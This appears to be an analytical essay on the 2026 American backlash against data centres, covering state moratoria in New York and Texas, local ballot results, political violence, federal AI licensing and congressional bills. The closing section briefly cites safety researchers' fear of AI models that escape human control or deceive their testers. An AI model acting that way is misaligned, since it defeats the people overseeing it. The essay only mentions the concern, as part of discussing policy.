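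On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a data-centre moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order halts for up to a year new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), officials will use the time to study data centres' effects on the electricity grid, water and air. Hochul also wants developers to contribute to grid upgrades and the state to reconsider their tax breaks.

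The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act alone (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). This bears on the commitment problem because a governor can withdraw an order more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Opponents therefore have reason to stay organised until the state adopts permanent rules.

Texas followed in August, when its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped approvals for large data centres to join the state's main grid until the grid's operator had audited their electricity use. About 300 large projects faced delays, but many others fell outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On 21 September, six weeks before an election, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. "Simply put, Texans must come first,"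 he said in a statement quoted in Lee's *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits* (2026).

*Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) describes a report in which two campaign groups identified 35 permitting actions that Texas regulators took in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium. Some may have concerned projects that the order did not cover, but a voter who had heard the word "moratorium" would have expected fewer.

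Abbott was responding to an electoral threat. Rural voters and lawmakers from both parties were worried about water and electricity bills, and his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who went on to win, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that James Talarico, who won a Texas seat in the US Senate, had promised to end a state tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost $3.3 billion.

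On 3 November voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal scholar Aziz Huq counts 46 losses in 47 votes across about 13 states. His figure probably covers the whole year, because his source, the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (2026), had already recorded four local votes by 11 August, all in favour of tighter limits.

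These measures varied in strength. In Ohio, which had 21 of the 41, five communities, including Piqua and Granville, banned data centres outright, and four banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some votes in Illinois were only advisory. Local measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry about a project, so opinion across the country is less one-sided than the 40-out-of-41 result.

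It is less clear that data centres decided larger races. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and Democrats won both houses of Congress. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

### The attacks of April 2026

In April 2026 a man attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. The same month, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, so the two attacks seem to reflect different complaints.

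Altman called for de-escalation, and police agencies began to monitor opposition to data centres. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) asked AI leaders to change how they talk about the technology. She argued that people who expect the end of the world become more willing to take or support extreme action, and pointed out that Altman and Elon Musk had both warned of catastrophe. Her advice is hard to follow if the warnings are sincere, because she also wants companies to be open about the risks, and an accurate description of a very large risk may sound apocalyptic however calmly an executive gives it. She also relies on a few violent cases, while millions of people have heard the same warnings without hurting anyone.

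There is little sign that the violence won concessions. Legislators in 14 states had proposed moratoria by the end of March, before the attacks, and the number was still 14 in July. Hochul issued her order three months after the attacks, when her legislature had already passed a bill. She and Abbott both justified their orders by the strain on electricity and water.

Campaigners kept asking for a pause, but for different reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium in December 2025 to "give democracy a chance to catch up" (quoted in Nichols). *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, presents a moratorium as leverage, the only way working people can force democratic control over AI. Sanders's reasoning is close to the relief-valve view, while Jacobin takes the revolutionary-pressure view without the violence.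 If Jacobin is right, campaigners should not trade a moratorium for lower electricity bills.

The companies mostly kept building, and in October they were still pursuing multibillion-dollar data centres (Bousquin, 2026, *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*). President Donald Trump was openly hostile to the opposition, saying that communities opposed to data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

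### What binds the companies that build AI models

Trump began 2026 by trying to stop states from regulating AI. In an earlier order, he had told federal regulators to withhold money for broadband and other projects from states that kept their AI laws, according to The Nation. In March his administration published a legislative framework in which Congress would override state AI laws, but the framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

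In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

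The Anthropic case limited AI models far more than any local ballot measure, and officials imposed the limit under existing trade law without a vote. It may have made the models safer, but it was poorly suited to calming the public. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in November, reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework, so the tests could do little to reassure people.

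Trump's own statements on AI changed several times that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later, the Washington Examiner reported that he had set up an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The task force and the remark about guardrails could be read as a response to public pressure before an election. His statement opposing robust regulation came after the election, as the revolutionary-pressure view would predict, but Trump has changed his position too often for one more change to prove much.

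Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's bill would set no binding federal safety standards.
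- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** this discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The table separates the rules that companies must already obey from those that politicians have only proposed.

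| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans and moratoria | Binding where adopted | Data centres in one town or county |
| New York's order | Binding for up to a year from July | Permits for data centres over 50 megawatts |
| Texas's orders | Binding until the state's audits are complete | Grid connections and state environmental permits |
| Trump's June order | In force, but voluntary for companies | Access to models before release |
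| Export controls | Binding, and used against Anthropic in June | Release of particular models |
| The three proposals in Congress | Not law | Nothing yet |

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. Some Democrats also want to limit the construction of data centres. Planetizen reported in November that Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, was among those urging a national moratorium.

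### Whether limits on buildings reach the models

Residents of a town that bans a data centre can still use a chatbot that runs on computers in another state. The town gives up little by refusing the building, because a data centre elsewhere is a close substitute. The historical cases therefore suggest that local abandonment will spread quickly while the technology survives, as has happened so far.

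National figures also suggest that data-centre construction is continuing despite the backlash. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that capacity in the main American data-centre markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, and that Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in construction. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the cancellations and moratoria as real but only part of what is happening.

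Although the industry grew, it might have grown faster without opposition. Only 1.4 percent of the space in the main markets was vacant, so a company that lost a project could not easily rent a replacement. Local approval now limits where companies can build, as electricity and fibre-optic connections already did. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) warns that successful measures could substantially reduce the computing capacity available for AI.

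The amount of capacity that opponents remove depends on how many blocked projects developers move elsewhere. Suppose opponents stop ten data centres of equal size, and developers rebuild seven of them elsewhere in the country a year later. The country is short of ten centres for that year but only three afterwards. A tracker would record ten cancellations whether or not any were rebuilt, so we can't tell from the published totals how much computing power AI companies have permanently lost.

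Some projects may move to places where people find it harder to object. Vasundhara Kaul and Daniel Schiff of Purdue University found that American counties with larger non-white populations have more data centres, even after allowing for population, available land and state tax policy. Interviewed by Grossmann (2026) in *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*, they warned that powerful groups tend to push harms onto people with less power. Their study did not track where rejected projects went, so it is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that refusals move the burden elsewhere.

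A shortage of computing power could slow AI development or make it more expensive. It would not require a company to test whether its models can help someone carry out a cyberattack, or to withhold any that can. Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, similarly argue that governments still need to hold AI companies accountable. A moratorium on data centers may make this harder if legislators act as though it has dealt with AI.

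### Whether local wins calm people or encourage others

Opposition to data centres has spread quickly. Data Center Watch found that the number of active groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and by the second quarter it counted 843, in every state except Hawaii. In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban, and the campaign's organisers wanted other cities to do the same (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

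Some places are now restricting data centres before anyone has proposed one. O'Connor (2026), in *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*, reported that Dover-Foxcroft was considering a six-month ban even though a developer was unlikely to want to build there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that state and local governments from Alaska to Florida are doing the same. After New York and Texas acted, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named Arizona, Kansas, New Hampshire, Ohio and Oklahoma as states where a pause could come next.

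The spread of opposition after victories is weaker evidence against the relief-valve view than it looks, because defeats seem to have spread it too. After Mills vetoed Maine's bill, opponents around the country turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state policy. If people organise after both victories and defeats, a common cause more likely explains the spread, and the obvious one is that companies are proposing more data centres in more places.

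The relief-valve view also includes a narrower claim, that people calm down where they have won. There is no good evidence on this yet. Researchers could test it by comparing towns that narrowly approved a ban with towns that narrowly rejected one, to see whether residents were still angry about AI a year later. But the industry lost 40 of 41 votes in November, so there are hardly any rejections to compare.

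The opposition that has spread is mostly lawful. Residents have used petitions, zoning boards and referendums, and one petition against a project in Tennessee gathered more than 500,000 signatures. These efforts resemble the textile workers' campaign of the 1870s more than the strikes of 1842. People who can win by voting have less reason to use force, even if each victory encourages the next town to make the same demand.

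When a state refuses to regulate, the issue can also move to the federal government. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed state rules for data centres, and one of his officials then urged Congress to adopt such rules (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*). A state that regulates alone may lose investment to its neighbours, and a national rule would remove that risk.

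### Huq's case for going beyond the local

Huq argues in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Jacobin, 2026) that local victories cannot deal with the main economic danger. A few companies are borrowing heavily to build computing power, and they can recover the money only by selling AI on a vast scale. Huq doubts that AI will greatly raise productivity, so he expects the companies to sell it mainly as a cheap replacement for office workers.

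Huq describes the AI companies' position as "heads I win, tails you lose". If they succeed, income will move from workers to the owners of capital. Most democracies tax capital more lightly than wages, so governments will have less money just when more people need help. If the companies fail, Huq expects them to demand a rescue like the one banks received in 2008 and 2009, because their shares now make up so much of the stock market and of Americans' pensions.

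A zoning ban affects neither outcome much. Huq therefore wants opponents to work at a larger scale, starting with the states because he thinks federal action is blocked for now. He wants states to make technology companies bear the social costs of data centres, and he hopes this will eventually lead to national regulation. The history of railroad regulation offers some support for this plan, because Congress regulated the railroads only after the states had tried. But the federal law also helped many of the railroads, and AI companies facing dozens of state laws could likewise ask Congress for a single weaker one.

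The argument is weakest where it allows only two possibilities. AI could raise productivity while replacing some workers, and some companies could fail without threatening the whole financial system. Huq also concedes that voters perceive the dilemma "only weakly". He sees their fears as an opportunity for the political left to offer a fuller explanation, so people who voted against a building because of its noise have not yet agreed to his programme.

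### Who will lead the backlash

*Artificial Debates* agrees that someone will try to organise these fears, but expects that person to be an opportunistic populist who demands a ban on AI. It gives three reasons. A radical slogan is easier to communicate than a careful policy. Many voters are already persuaded. In two groups that together make up 45 percent of the British population, 97 percent and 83 percent of people are concerned about AI. And supporters of AI have never convincingly explained to the public why anyone is building it.

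The third reason helps to explain November's results. Even in the most AI-friendly group in the British survey, 42 percent were excited and 46 percent concerned, and the author doubts that its members would go to a town meeting to defend a data centre. The backlash also draws on the wider grievances that populists use. Ruddock quotes a Texas organiser who said rural voters had noticed that the politicians closing their schools were giving billions to data centres.

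So far, though, events have not followed the prediction closely. Local groups were active in nearly every state before the national campaigns took up the issue, and no new party formed around it. Established politicians from both parties competed for these voters by offering pauses, audits and an end to tax breaks. When mainstream parties take up a demand this quickly, they leave less room for a populist with a more extreme one. A populist could still find an opening if the pauses expire and little has changed. A movement against job losses would also be harder to satisfy than one against buildings, since choosing a different site would not help office workers who lose their jobs.

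The prediction that the economic backlash will fail has not been properly tested either. Opponents of data centres have won by persuading local governments to refuse permits, but people who fear for their jobs have no similar permit to contest.

### Whether the public wants what safety researchers want

AI safety researchers worry mainly about models that escape human control, deceive their testers, or help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Voters in November were concerned instead about electricity costs, local control and land use, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

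The public shares some of the researchers' fears. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, reported by Our World in Data, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But voters can't ask for safety tests through a ballot measure on a data centre, so the results are little evidence of how much the public wants such tests.

The two sets of demands overlap most on slowing AI down. A national moratorium on data centres would please residents who dislike the buildings, and might also give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced models. The two groups would disagree about when it should end. Residents may be satisfied once developers pay for their own electricity and use less water, so construction could resume without the models being any safer. Researchers would want the decision to depend on safety test results, which is closer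 to what Schiff's bill would require for the release of a model.
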